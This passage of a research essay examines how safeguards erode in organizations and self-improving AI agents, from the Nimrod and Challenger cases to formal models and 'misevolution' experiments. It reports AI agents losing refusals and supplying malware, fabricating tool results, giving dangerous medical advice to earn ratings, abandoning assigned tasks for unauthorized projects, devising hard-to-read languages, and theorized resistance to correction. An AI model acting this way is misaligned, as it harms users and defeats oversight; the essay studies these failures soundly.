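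With practice, the pairs in the original experiment settled into interlocking patterns of play. If Cohen and Bacdayan are right that each player holds part of the pattern as a skill, a player who leaves takes half of the routine with them. Cohen and Bacdayan also warn that people automatically carry such routines into situations where the routines work badly.

Norms can outlast the people who started them, but perhaps not for long. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell (1961) seated small groups in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, but in darkness it seems to drift. At first most members were the experimenters' confederates and announced greatly exaggerated distances, and the real participants went along with them. After each round, the experimenters replaced the longest-serving member with a newcomer. The exaggeration lasted for about four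 or five rounds after the last confederate had left, and then estimates returned to normal.

No one had argued against the norm, but each newcomer moved the estimate slightly toward what they saw, a process Jacobs and Campbell called "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction". Karl Weick and David Gilfillan (1971) then taught each group one of two strategies for a task and replaced the members in the same way. Groups passed on the simpler strategy faithfully for many generations but soon abandoned the more complicated one.

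These results are discouraging for safety practices, because a newcomer who has never seen a wrong package go out has good reason to shorten the check slightly. But the experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because nothing was at stake in them and nobody trained the newcomers, explained the reason for the norm or punished departures from it, all of which a well-run pharmacy would do.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) estimated how fast organizations lose knowledge they don't use, from the production records of American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. In simplified form, their model is

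Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ

where Kₜ is a yard's stock of experience in month t, qₜ is the output it adds that month, and λ is the share of earlier experience that it retains. If λ were 1, a yard would forget nothing. Their estimate was about 0.75, a loss of a quarter each month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have 0.75¹², or about 3%, of its experience left after a year. Peter Thompson (2007) reanalyzed the Liberty ship program and found much slower forgetting, so the rate is uncertain even for this much-studied case. The model also measures know-how only through productivity. It can't show whether a yard was forgetting how to build quickly or how to build safely.

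### A reorganization that left duties without an owner

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refueling, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. One chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes how years of restructuring weakened the system meant to keep the aircraft safe.

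In the 1990s one senior officer, the Chief Engineer RAF, was responsible for the airworthiness (fitness to fly safely) of every RAF aircraft. Five auditors worked full time visiting the teams that managed the aircraft, and they reported directly to the officer who had delegated authority to those teams. The Chief Engineer also chaired regular reviews of each aircraft type, where the officers in charge had to defend its safety under questioning.

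The restructuring began with the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, which aimed partly to save money. In April 2000 the Ministry of Defence merged the logistics organizations of the army, navy and air force into one. It handed each type of equipment to a project team whose leader had wide freedom to manage it. The new organization's first head, General Sir Sam Cowan, set a target of cutting costs by 20% in about five years, and by mid-2002 his staff had launched more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives. During these changes, several safety duties ended up with no one responsible for them.

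| Duty | Owner in the 1990s | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Answering for the safety of all RAF aircraft | Chief Engineer RAF | The ministry abolished the post in 2000 |
| Questioning the officers in charge of each aircraft type | Reviews chaired by the Chief Engineer | The reviews disappeared along with the post |
| Inspecting flight safety throughout the RAF | Inspectorate of Flight Safety | In 2002 a joint center absorbed it, with authority to audit only one level down |
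| Analyzing trends in incidents and auditing air bases | The "Role Office" at Strike Command | Around 2005 a reorganization dispersed some of its staff, and it was unclear who took over |

After the joint center opened, the RAF reduced its own flight-safety staff, presumably believing that the center would continue the inspectorate's work. The center did not, so flight-safety inspections stopped without anyone deciding that they should. Haddon-Cave wrote that the changes had "orphaned" risk, "with everyone involved but no-one responsible".

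Group Captain George Baber, who led the Nimrod team, had to deliver results on time and within budget. He was also its project engineer, responsible for safety and good engineering practice. The ministry commonly let qualified engineers hold both posts, which combined delivery and safety in one person, much as the pharmacy's merger combined filling and checking. Baber's immediate superiors might have caught problems, but until 2005 they were in turn a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, none of whom could realistically challenge an engineer's judgment about airworthiness.

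During these years his team was responsible for the Nimrod's safety case, a documented argument that an aircraft is safe to fly. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports the inquiry's verdict that the work took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave said in a speech to the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK Conference, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, that the ministry had outsourced the safety case and received a large amount of paper saying the aircraft was safe.

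Haddon-Cave traced the decline by comparing the lines of authority before and after the changes, using letters of delegation, meeting records and interviews. One of Baber's letters, from November 2003, ran to 31 paragraphs and mentioned his airworthiness duties only in the last. Records of an airworthiness committee that the Chief Engineer had once chaired showed that increasingly junior officers were chairing it. By 2004 there was serious discussion of abolishing the committee, but Baber himself argued successfully for keeping it.

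Haddon-Cave also asked Cowan whether anyone had assessed the risks of the cost-cutting program as a whole. Cowan replied that his staff would assess each measure separately. Haddon-Cave rejected this defense because hundreds of measures together could distract people and shift their priorities even if each was harmless alone. An AI-run firm that approves its edits one at a time likewise fails to assess their combined effect.

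Audits missed the problem. In February 2004 a preliminary audit report called the Nimrod team's system for managing safety "comprehensive and robust", and in September 2005 another audit praised the team's process for delegating duties. Audits then tended to check whether staff followed procedures. Nobody was still regularly examining whether the aircraft was safe, as the Chief Engineer's reviews had done.

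Haddon-Cave judged the reorganization a significant cause of the accident, but how much it contributed is harder to say. He admitted that he could not separate the effects of the individual changes, and budget cuts, two wars and delays to the Nimrod's replacement added pressure at the same time. Some changes also came too late to explain the flawed safety case. In April 2005 the ministry removed the level of command that had supervised Baber's airworthiness duties, and he said he felt "abandoned", but his team had finished the safety case the month before.

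*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a self-published critique, argues that the decline began much earlier, under a policy dating from January 1988, and that the Chief Engineer's organization continued it through the 1990s. If that is right, the reorganization abolished a post that had already failed to stop the decline. The case is therefore better evidence of how safety duties end up with no one responsible for them than of how much safety a stable structure would have preserved.

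### Decay under a stable structure

Safety practices can also decay without any reorganization. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, engineers analyzed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and recorded that judgment in the formal review before the next launch. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging new damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On her account, the engineers and managers were following the rules, because they approved each new exception through the official review procedure.

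Scott Snook described a different kind of decay in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In April 1994, two American fighter jets patrolling northern Iraq shot down two American army helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Units in the operation had gradually adapted their procedures to their daily work, and the helicopter crews were using a different radio frequency from the fighters. Each adaptation made sense locally and caused no trouble while the units worked apart. When they had to work together, each unit relied on the others to follow rules the others had stopped following. Snook called this gradual departure of local practice from written procedure "practical drift".

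Keeping the organization's structure fixed would not have prevented either accident. At NASA, the standard for acceptable damage shifted while the review process stayed the same, and in Iraq, everyday practice moved away from written rules that were still in force. But both accounts reconstruct events after a disaster, and an investigator who already knows the outcome can easily find a path that leads to it. Neither account shows how often organizations make similar exceptions and adaptations without harm.

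### How far the findings carry over to agents

The survival studies cover organizations that seldom changed. The 136 airlines averaged fewer than one recorded change each in 23 years, so they offer little basis for predicting what happens to a firm that restructures every half hour. If each change brings six months of added risk, as in the invented example above, a firm that changes every month never leaves the risky period. But if the risk comes from people having to learn new roles, it should be smaller for agents, which need little retraining. An AI-run firm would also get far more practice at handling change than any airline. That practice might help it stay in business through a restructuring, but it could still lose a safeguard each time.

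An AI-run firm can avoid the losses of ordinary turnover by copying its agents exactly, but replacing the underlying model is more disruptive. Jacobs and Campbell replaced one member at a time, so newcomers always heard the norm from people who already followed it. When a provider updates a model that every agent in a firm uses, all the members change at once and can learn the norm only from the records. Tendencies from the new model's training could also pull the agents' conduct back toward the model's defaults, much as the participants' eyesight pulled their estimates back toward normal.

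Career ambition and fatigue both mattered in the Nimrod case. Haddon-Cave describes officers on two-year postings who saw cost savings as the way to promotion, and staff worn down by one initiative after another. AI agents have no careers and do not get tired, but an AI-run firm's optimizer can recreate the effect of ambition if it keeps whichever workflow scores best on cost. Normalization of deviance can arise without ambition or fatigue, wherever a reviewer treats the last accepted exception as the new standard. Agents that find old exceptions in shared memory run that risk too.

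The loss of duties seems likely to carry over most directly to AI-run organizations, because it came more from structure than from human weakness. When the RAF cut its flight-safety staff, it relied on a mistaken belief about what another unit would do. An agent redesigning a workflow can make the same mistake, particularly if a duty was customary and no prompt mentions it. One advantage of human organizations is that people can remember a lost duty. People at the Nimrods' home base still remembered the Role Office and told the inquiry that they did not know where its work had gone. An AI-run firm that has replaced its agents and condensed their memories may have nobody left who would notice such a loss.

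## Formal models of goals and safeguards under repeated change

No human firm has restructured itself ten times a day for years, so business records cannot show how that pace would affect safeguards. A formal model can represent any pace, but its results depend on its assumptions.

### How small risks add up

Suppose every change to a firm's structure has the same probability q of breaking a certain safeguard, whatever happened before, and nobody repairs it. The safeguard survives one change with probability 1 − q, and n changes with probability

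(1 − q)ⁿ

The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Firm | Risk per change | Number of changes | Chance that the safeguard survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run, ten changes a day | 0.1% | 300 in 30 days | 74% |
| AI-run, ten changes a day | 0.1% | 3,650 in a year | 2.6% |
| Human, one change a year | 5% | 10 in ten years | 60% |

Each change at the AI-run firm is fifty times less likely to remove the safeguard than a change at the human firm, but the AI-run firm makes so many changes that it has a 50% chance of losing the safeguard within ten weeks.

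The formula assumes independence, meaning that a safeguard's chance of surviving the next change is the same however many changes it has already survived. In practice, safeguards that have survived many changes would tend to have a better chance, because some safeguards are more exposed than others and the exposed ones fail sooner. Suppose protected rules make half of all safeguards unbreakable, while the other half face a risk of 0.2% per change. The average risk at the first change is still 0.1%, but about 50% of the safeguards survive the year instead of 2.6%. Dependence can also lower survival, for example if each workaround makes the next one easier.

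The chance that at least one change does damage is no greater than the sum of the separate risks, whether or not those risks are independent. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, apply this to agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the language model stays fixed. The tests have a small chance of wrongly approving each update, and these chances must add up to no more than a set limit for the whole run. With ten changes a day and a limit of 5% for the year, each approval may have at most a 1 in 73,000 chance of being wrong. A firm that cannot test that thoroughly has to make fewer changes to stay within the limit.

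Repairing broken safeguards changes the result. If a firm makes ten changes a day and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking the safeguard, the safeguard breaks after about 100 days on average. If the firm takes ten days to restore it, the safeguard works 100 days out of every 110, or 91% of the time. If the firm takes 100 days, the safeguard works 50% of the time. The repair time includes the time it takes to notice the break. Nothing in the pharmacy's log showed that the independent check had gone, so repair might not start until patients complained.

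Priorities can also shift gradually. If a firm makes 3,650 changes in a year and each moves its priorities one unit up or down at random, the typical net shift is √3,650, or about 60 units. If the changes average a tenth of a unit in one direction, that bias alone adds 365 units. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, derives a bound on drift with the same two rates. The bound grows linearly when quality keeps rising, and with the square root of the number of changes when quality has no trend. The square-root rate does not follow from the derivation, which adds up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction. That sum grows linearly even if the changes cancel out.

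### Selection against a safeguard that nobody scores

An optimizer can also remove a safeguard without any accident, by steadily preferring versions that lack it. Suppose a firm keeps many versions of a workflow and, in each round, retains them in proportion to their scores. Evolutionary theorists call this replicator dynamics. The safeguard costs 2% of measured performance, so versions with it score 0.98 and versions without it score 1. If x is the share of versions that have the safeguard, the share in the next round is

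x′ = 0.98x / (0.98x + 1 − x)

The odds, x/(1 − x), therefore shrink by a factor of 0.98 each round. If 99% of versions have the safeguard at the start, the odds are 99 to 1. They are even when

99 × 0.98ⁿ = 1, which gives n = ln 99 / (−ln 0.98) = 4.595 / 0.0202 ≈ 227

At ten rounds a day, the share of versions with the safeguard falls from 99% to 50% in about 23 days. The decline is easy to miss at first because 93% of versions still have the safeguard after 100 rounds. The share then drops to 64% after 200 rounds and 19% after 300.

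If the owner changes the score to deduct 4% from any version without the safeguard, the odds in favor of the safeguard grow by a factor of 0.98/0.96, or about 1.021, each round. The share of versions with the safeguard then climbs from 50% back to 99% in about 223 rounds. The penalty only has to exceed the score lost to the safeguard, but recovery also requires that some version still contain it. The equation never lets a share reach zero, whereas a real pool of twenty versions can lose its last copy. A search like AFlow, which adopts a new best workflow as soon as its average score is higher, could drop the safeguard in a single round.

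It is harder to score the safeguard itself than the trace it leaves. A penalty for a missing checker's signature would not have stopped the pharmacy's merger, because the merged agent signs as checker. Averages can hide the loss too, as a rule from Cai and colleagues shows. They split the effect of an update into its effect on tasks the agent currently fails and its effect on tasks it already handles well. An update is safe to adopt if

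L > (1 − Z) × δ

where L is what the improvement on failed tasks adds to the overall score, Z is the current failure rate, and δ is the largest average change the firm tolerates on the tasks it handles well. Take an agent that fails 10% of its tasks and an update with L = 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.02, the update can lose at most 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 elsewhere, so it gains at least 0.012 overall. If δ is 0.05, the possible loss is 0.045 and the rule refuses the update. The full rule also allows for measurement error.

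The pharmacy's merger raised wrong packages from one to nine in 10,000. That average change of 0.0008 is far below either limit, so the limit on retained tasks would not block the merger. A separate test using only misread prescriptions would expose the loss at once, because the share of misreadings caught falls from nine in ten to one in ten. To protect a safeguard, a firm therefore has to measure its performance on the cases it is meant to catch.

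Even a gate that always measures its score correctly can approve a steady decline. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this by constructing an agent whose tests have a time limit. In a version with ten tasks, the agent at first solves all ten, but too slowly for any to count. Each update makes one solution fast enough to count but loses another.

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved at all |
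|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because the measured score rises each time, and no deception is involved. A safeguard whose benefits appear only after the test has ended could disappear in the same way. Periodic retesting with a longer limit reveals the loss, but Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift can grow if the source of the updates adapts to the retesting schedule.

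They also prove that if updates can run for an unlimited time and can depend on the gate's verdict, no automated gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a program that computes the gate's verdict, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. This is a worst-case result, and good gates for narrower kinds of change remain possible. The proof does not cover gates that consult a person.

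### Why a capable agent may protect its goals

The models discussed so far treat agents as indifferent to their own goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives a reason to expect agents to resist changes to their goals. An agent judges a proposed change to itself by the goals it has now. If the change would replace those goals, all its later actions would serve something else, which is a bad outcome by its present goals. For example, an agent that loves books would reject a modification that made it want to burn them.

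That example comes from a conference presentation, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), in which Omohundro also lists three exceptions. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its own stored goals. It might adopt a preference for retaliation to make a threat credible. Or, if storing its goals takes a lot of resources, it might delete parts that it expects never to use. Omohundro thought this last case unlikely, but a language model's prompt has limited room, so it is a real risk for rarely used rules such as the pharmacy's recall procedure.

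Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized the argument and proved that whether an agent keeps its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. At each step, their agent chooses an action and also the policy, or the goals, that it will have at the next step. A utility function scores outcomes between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes the expected sum of future scores, with later ones counting for less.

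| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Who it expects to make later choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Its present or its modified self | Rewrites its goals so that every outcome gets a perfect score |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present self | Is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Its modified self | Makes only harmless modifications |

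Everitt and colleagues prove that every later choice the realistic agent makes is as good, by the original utility function, as the choice the original policy would have made. An earlier result in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered only agents that modify themselves when they strictly gain by it. The newer result also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

An AI-run firm whose optimizer may rewrite its own score resembles the hedonistic agent. If the firm fixes the score but tests each new workflow only on today's orders, it resembles the ignorant agent, because nobody asks what edits the new workflow will lead to. The firm would have to predict those later edits for the theorem's protection to apply. But the realistic agent keeps mistaken goals as firmly as good ones, and Everitt and colleagues note that it will resist designers who try to correct them. It would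 therefore block authorized changes as well as drift.

The theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that assumption. Let ε be the most by which a choice can fall short of the best one, and let γ be the weight of the next step's utility relative to this step's. The value that the agent can lose through self-modification, measured at step t, is then at most

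min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

With an error tolerance of ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent can attain a utility of at most 100. Its worst possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, 1 after about 460 steps, and the full 100 after about 920. The loss grows because the agent discounts future harm, so an agent that tolerates small errors may accept a modification whose harm comes late.

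By contrast, mistaken beliefs about the goals, the environment or the right discount rate do not compound. An agent that has such beliefs but chooses perfectly never adopts a modification that looks worse to it. These are worst-case results for agents that can modify themselves without limit and without human correction. Language-model agents choose imperfectly, so the pessimistic result fits them better than the theorem of Everitt and colleagues does.

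### An organization with no single evaluator

All these theorems concern an agent with one utility function, and a firm of many agents may not have one. Omohundro remarked in the talk that conflict between parts that are each rational often makes a collective irrational. Suppose three agents in the pharmacy decide on restructurings by majority vote, with these invented rankings:

| Agent | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
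|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | Current structure | Plan C | Plan B | Plan A |
| Purchasing | Plan A | Current structure | Plan C | Plan B |
| Customer service | Plan B | Plan A | Current structure | Plan C |

Plan A beats the current structure, plan B then beats plan A, and plan C beats plan B, each by two votes to one. Plan C is the current structure without the independent check, and all three agents rank it below the structure they started with. No agent's goals changed, and every agent voted according to its own ranking.

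The agents went wrong by judging one proposal at a time. If they had foreseen the whole sequence, purchasing and customer service would have opposed plan A, but it is hard to expect that much foresight from agents facing ten proposals a day.

A firm's goals can therefore change even if every member's goals stay the same. The theorem might extend to a firm in which one evaluator predicts the effects of every change and judges them all by one fixed standard. In this example, a weaker safeguard would be enough. The firm could compare each proposal with a reference structure from a fixed date, as well as with the structure it would replace. Plan C would then lose to the original structure by three votes to none.

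### The claim that isolated agent societies lose their safety

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the far more pessimistic claim that a group of agents cannot have continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety all at once. They define each of these conditions technically. Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another.

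- *Continuous self-evolution.* In each round the agents produce a set of N texts, may filter them by a selection rule of their own, and retrain on what remains.
- *Complete isolation.* Given the agents' present state, their next state does not depend on any further information about human safety standards.
- *Safety.* A reference distribution π* gives the probability that each text z should have under human safety standards, with nearly all the probability on a set of safe texts. If Pₜ(z) is the probability that the agents produce z in round t, their distance from safety is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ π*(z) log(π*(z) / Pₜ(z)). Safety declines as D grows.

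The proof has three steps.

1. Processing information cannot add to it. What the agents' state reveals about π* can therefore stay the same or shrink from round to round, but it cannot grow.
2. A finite sample misses rare behavior. If the agents produce some kind of safe text with probability p, all N samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. At p = 1 in 10,000 and N = 1,000, that happens 90% of the time.
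3. When the sample contains neither that behavior nor anything close to it, retraining makes the behavior rarer still. The lost probability goes either to unsafe texts or to a narrower range of safe ones, and D rises in both cases.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Wang and colleagues assume. They prove the first step, but it allows safety to stay constant forever. Their formal conclusion is therefore that isolated self-evolution "typically moves toward" degradation once parts of the safe set have become rare, which is weaker than the claim of impossibility. Their safety measure also counts a loss of variety as a loss of safety, so a society that gave the same harmless answer to everything would score badly.

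The definitions also allow agents to filter their own texts with a rule that never changes. A firm that started with an accurate safety filter and kept it fixed could permanently keep unsafe texts out of the training data without new information from outside, though its agents might still grow repetitive. The theorem also concerns retraining, whereas many restructurings change only prompts, roles or routing.

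Wang and colleagues built two systems of agents on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, and ran each for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner set problems for a solver, and both learned from the results through reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and saved summaries in memory. After every round, the researchers tried to make the agents comply with 50 harmful requests and asked them 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

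Both systems became easier to manipulate and less truthful. The average harmfulness of the reinforcement-learning system's answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The memory system resisted harmful requests better but lost truthfulness faster. The model was already doing badly at the start. The researchers had no comparison group that received outside correction, so the experiment doesn't show that isolation caused the decline.

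The Moltbook observations are weaker evidence. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others announced that they had joined it and began writing its scripture. Agents added details to a thread about destroying human civilization. When one agent posted what looked like a secret access key, others joked along but also advised replacing the key. One agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeating the same irrelevant compliment. Several took up a proposal for a compressed symbolic language that people would struggle to read.

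Wang and colleagues present these cases as representative, but they did not measure how often such cases occurred or whether they became more common. Moltbook was also not isolated. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an access key could post as an agent, and some of the most widely shared posts came from human marketing accounts or had never appeared on the site. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found only modest drift in what individual agents wrote about, and no convergence among agents that interacted directly. That study measured the meaning of posts, not safety, but its results don't support the idea that an agent society steadily makes its members drift.

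Outside correction breaks the isolation condition, so the argument for decay no longer applies, but this doesn't show that safety holds. Suppose safe behavior loses 5% of its current share each round. Without correction, 36% of the original share is left after 20 rounds. If each round then includes a correction that closes a fifth of the remaining gap to full safety, the share settles at about 83%, which is still below where it started.

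Wang and colleagues proposed several corrections but did not test them. An outside verifier, either a set of rules or a human reviewer, could remove unsafe texts before the agents learn from them. The operator could compare the agents with the original model every few rounds and restore an earlier version if they had drifted too far. They also suggested having agents delete their oldest memories, but this could backfire in a firm whose oldest memories include the reasons for its safety practices.

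Isolation in the theorem concerns information about safety, so an AI-run firm can be largely isolated even though it has customers, suppliers and perhaps regulators. Customers who report only on price and delivery time, for example, give the firm plenty of feedback but almost no corrective information about safety.

### Persistence through turnover and repair

A firm that constantly replaces its agents can still keep a capability if the remaining parts can rebuild what a replacement removes. Sunehag (2026) defines this formally in *From Grind to Grasp*. A capability persists if, after any one of a specified set of disturbances, the organization can still complete the task within its work budget and finish in a state from which it could do so again. In Sunehag's example, a word is kept both in shared storage and in a member's memory. If the member leaves or the storage loses its copy, the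 next run restores the missing copy from the other. The budget must cover this repair as well as the task.

The definition requires a successful run between one disturbance and the next, which rarely used safeguards may not meet. Suppose the pharmacy's recall procedure exists only in the shared manual and in one agent's memory. On Monday the firm replaces the agent, and on Tuesday it condenses the manual and cuts the procedure. Because nobody handled a recall in between, nothing prompted the firm to restore the first copy before it lost the second. A firm could prevent this by rehearsing such procedures after every restructuring that affects them.

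Sunehag also calculates that if workers differ in ability and each suits exactly one role, replacing k of them at once can require k(k − 1)/2 trials to find out who should do what. Replacing ten workers at once can take 45 trials, while replacing them one at a time takes none because each newcomer has only one vacancy to fill. Identical copies of an agent avoid the problem, but a new model with different strengths may not.

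Keeping old promises also makes it more work to replace a component. If the new component must give the same responses as the old one, and those responses can't be described more briefly than by listing them, the work of switching grows in proportion to their number. Ignoring them takes only a small, fixed amount of work, so an optimizer that minimizes only the work of switching would ignore them. If the old records stay accessible, however, a small adapter that looks up the responses is enough to preserve them.

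Unwanted goals can persist in the same way. Sunehag describes an incident that OpenAI and outside investigators reported in August 2026, in which agents in hundreds of separate runs used shared files as message boards. Later agents read the notes, abandoned their assigned tasks and joined unauthorized projects that agents in earlier runs had started.

*Goals That Grow Back*, by Goertzel, distinguishes three ways of having a goal. A goal is stored if a sentence states it, and stable if the system vets its deliberate changes to keep them from leading away from it. It is possessed if the system's ordinary activity would restore it after someone deleted the sentence. The test for the pharmacy would be to copy the firm, delete the rule requiring an independent check from the copy, and see whether the agents there bring the check back.

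The idea of a stable goal comes from Goertzel's *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), which uses contraction mappings, rules under which each step shrinks the distance to a target. The newer work extends this to damage and forgetting, which no vetting procedure can catch. A simple version of the result, with invented numbers, lets dₙ be the distance from the goal after round n:

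dₙ₊₁ = 0.9dₙ + 1

If repair removes a tenth of the distance in each round, while changes and damage add one unit, a distance that starts below 10 never exceeds 10. If repair removes a fixed half unit per round, the distance grows by half a unit each time without limit, even though each step looks small. In Goertzel's account, the gate that vets changes should therefore check whether the firm has recovered from the last change before allowing the next.

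*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proves that corrections can undo at most the drift in components the repairer can edit. If ten components have drifted and four are prompts, rewriting prompts can undo no more than 40% of the drift. When a provider has changed the model's weights, a firm that can edit only text may be unable to undo the effect.

The distinction between stored, stable and possessed goals is useful for asking what a firm would lose if a file disappeared, but so far it is only theoretical. Goertzel says that some existing agents could possess goals and describes how to measure this, but leaves the experiments for later. A reader also raised a serious objection in a comment on the essay. The measure counts any movement away from the current goal, whether it is damage or a justified correction, so a system that possesses a bad goal could return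 to it after being corrected. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent has the same defect. A firm that restores its own commitments would need a reference copy that its owner can revise but its agents cannot, and its repair process would have to restore the owner's latest version.

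## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own workflow and memory

The formal models show how repeated changes could wear away a safeguard. To test whether this happens in real agents, researchers let an agent improve itself and compare its behavior before and after. In the broadest such study, Shao and colleagues tested changes to an agent's workflow, memory, tools and model weights. They call self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution".

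### A workflow search that removed refusals

In the workflow test, Shao and colleagues ran AFlow's search for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The search started from a single call to the model and raised accuracy on its validation problems from 81.6% to 93.3%. The researchers then sent the original and final workflows 160 requests for malware from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. The final workflow refused 5.6% of the requests, down from 36.3% for the original, and supplied the harmful code for 83.1%, up from 54.4%.

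The final workflow looked harmless. It had the model write three independent answers and then choose the most consistent one in an "ensemble" step. When the request was for a program that sends spam from hijacked computers, two of the answers only printed a message pretending to contact the attacker's control server, while the third had working code to connect to it and receive commands. The ensemble step was meant to pick the best code, but it chose the third answer, the most dangerous one, because it followed the request most completely.

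The same step may explain the lost refusals. If it always selects a program over a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three answers are refusals. If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, that would happen 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the observed 5.6%. The study did not test this explanation, and three answers from one model to the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the match may be partly luck.

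The model's weights stayed the same, so the loss came from how the new workflow used the model. The pharmacy's merger was similar in that no agent's dispositions changed. But the model already complied with most malware requests before the search began. RedCode-Gen also measures refusals that developers train into models, so it cannot show whether a firm's own commitments would have survived.

### Memories that change conduct

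For the memory test, the coding agent SE-Agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and extracted strategies from its attempts. The share of problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%. Its refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its memories came from ordinary software repair. The test prompt now also told the agent to learn from its earlier successes, so some of the drop in refusals may come from a longer prompt focused on finishing tasks, regardless of what the memories contained.

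An agent with memory can also learn to chase good ratings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how an agent stores interactions that earned good feedback, then retrieves them when a new task looks similar. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and their ratings, and gave them to seven models. The models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average when they had the records, and in none when they didn't. When a user reported a gunshot wound to the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested rest and steady breathing because emergency referrals had earned poor ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 overrode a similar record and told the user to call an ambulance.

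The researchers had made these records extremely lopsided. In the customer-service cases, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explanations of company policy only 2% of the time. The prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The test shows what a biased memory can do to an agent, but little about how often agents build up such a memory by themselves.

A smaller test is relevant to norms of honesty, such as the pharmacy's norm that agents report their own mistakes. The researchers gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool, and made the tool fail. Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 22 tasks when it had a memory of past plans and in 19 when it did not. GPT-4.1 did so in 21 tasks with the memory and 18 without it. A difference of three tasks could easily be chance.

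Agents can also carry old assumptions into new work through the tools they write. One agent wrote a tool that made two directories identical, which was right for its first task. It then reused the tool to update a single configuration file, and this could have deleted all the other files in the target directory. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases.

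### Sudden collapse and gradual decay

Shao and colleagues also followed two kinds of change over time. In one experiment, a customer-service agent served simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored their ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on the same ten requests. Its conduct was stable until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. Levitt and March's warning about exceptions applies here, because the agent turned a single exception into a general rule.

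Safety declined gradually when a model retrained itself. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding tasks, solves them and learns from the results. Researchers ran it for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The share of safe responses trended downward throughout. For one 7-billion-parameter model that others had already trained this way, the share fell from 64.0% to 59.5%. For a coding model of the same size, the refusal rate on malware fell from 31.3% to 0.6%.

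The training tasks contained nothing harmful. To test whether the training method was responsible for the drop in safety, the researchers took the correct solutions from the coding model's self-training and trained the original model to imitate them. The original model gave safe responses on 70.5% of HarmBench before any training, 63.5% after the usual self-training, and 52.25% after imitation. The researchers suspect that the pressure to improve at coding overwrites safety training.

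A gradual decline gives some warning to anyone who tests a firm at intervals, because each test comes out slightly worse than the last. Before the refund there was no decline, and a weekly test could have missed the sudden collapse for days. Testing an agent after any unusual decision that earned a reward might catch such a collapse sooner. But this one occurred in a single simulated history, with only ten test requests at each check, so nobody knows how typical it is.

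Long business simulations also show sudden failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes results from Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down, usually without recovering. The breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the agent's context was. These are failures of competence and do not show a change in what the agent values.

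### How far the remedies restored safety

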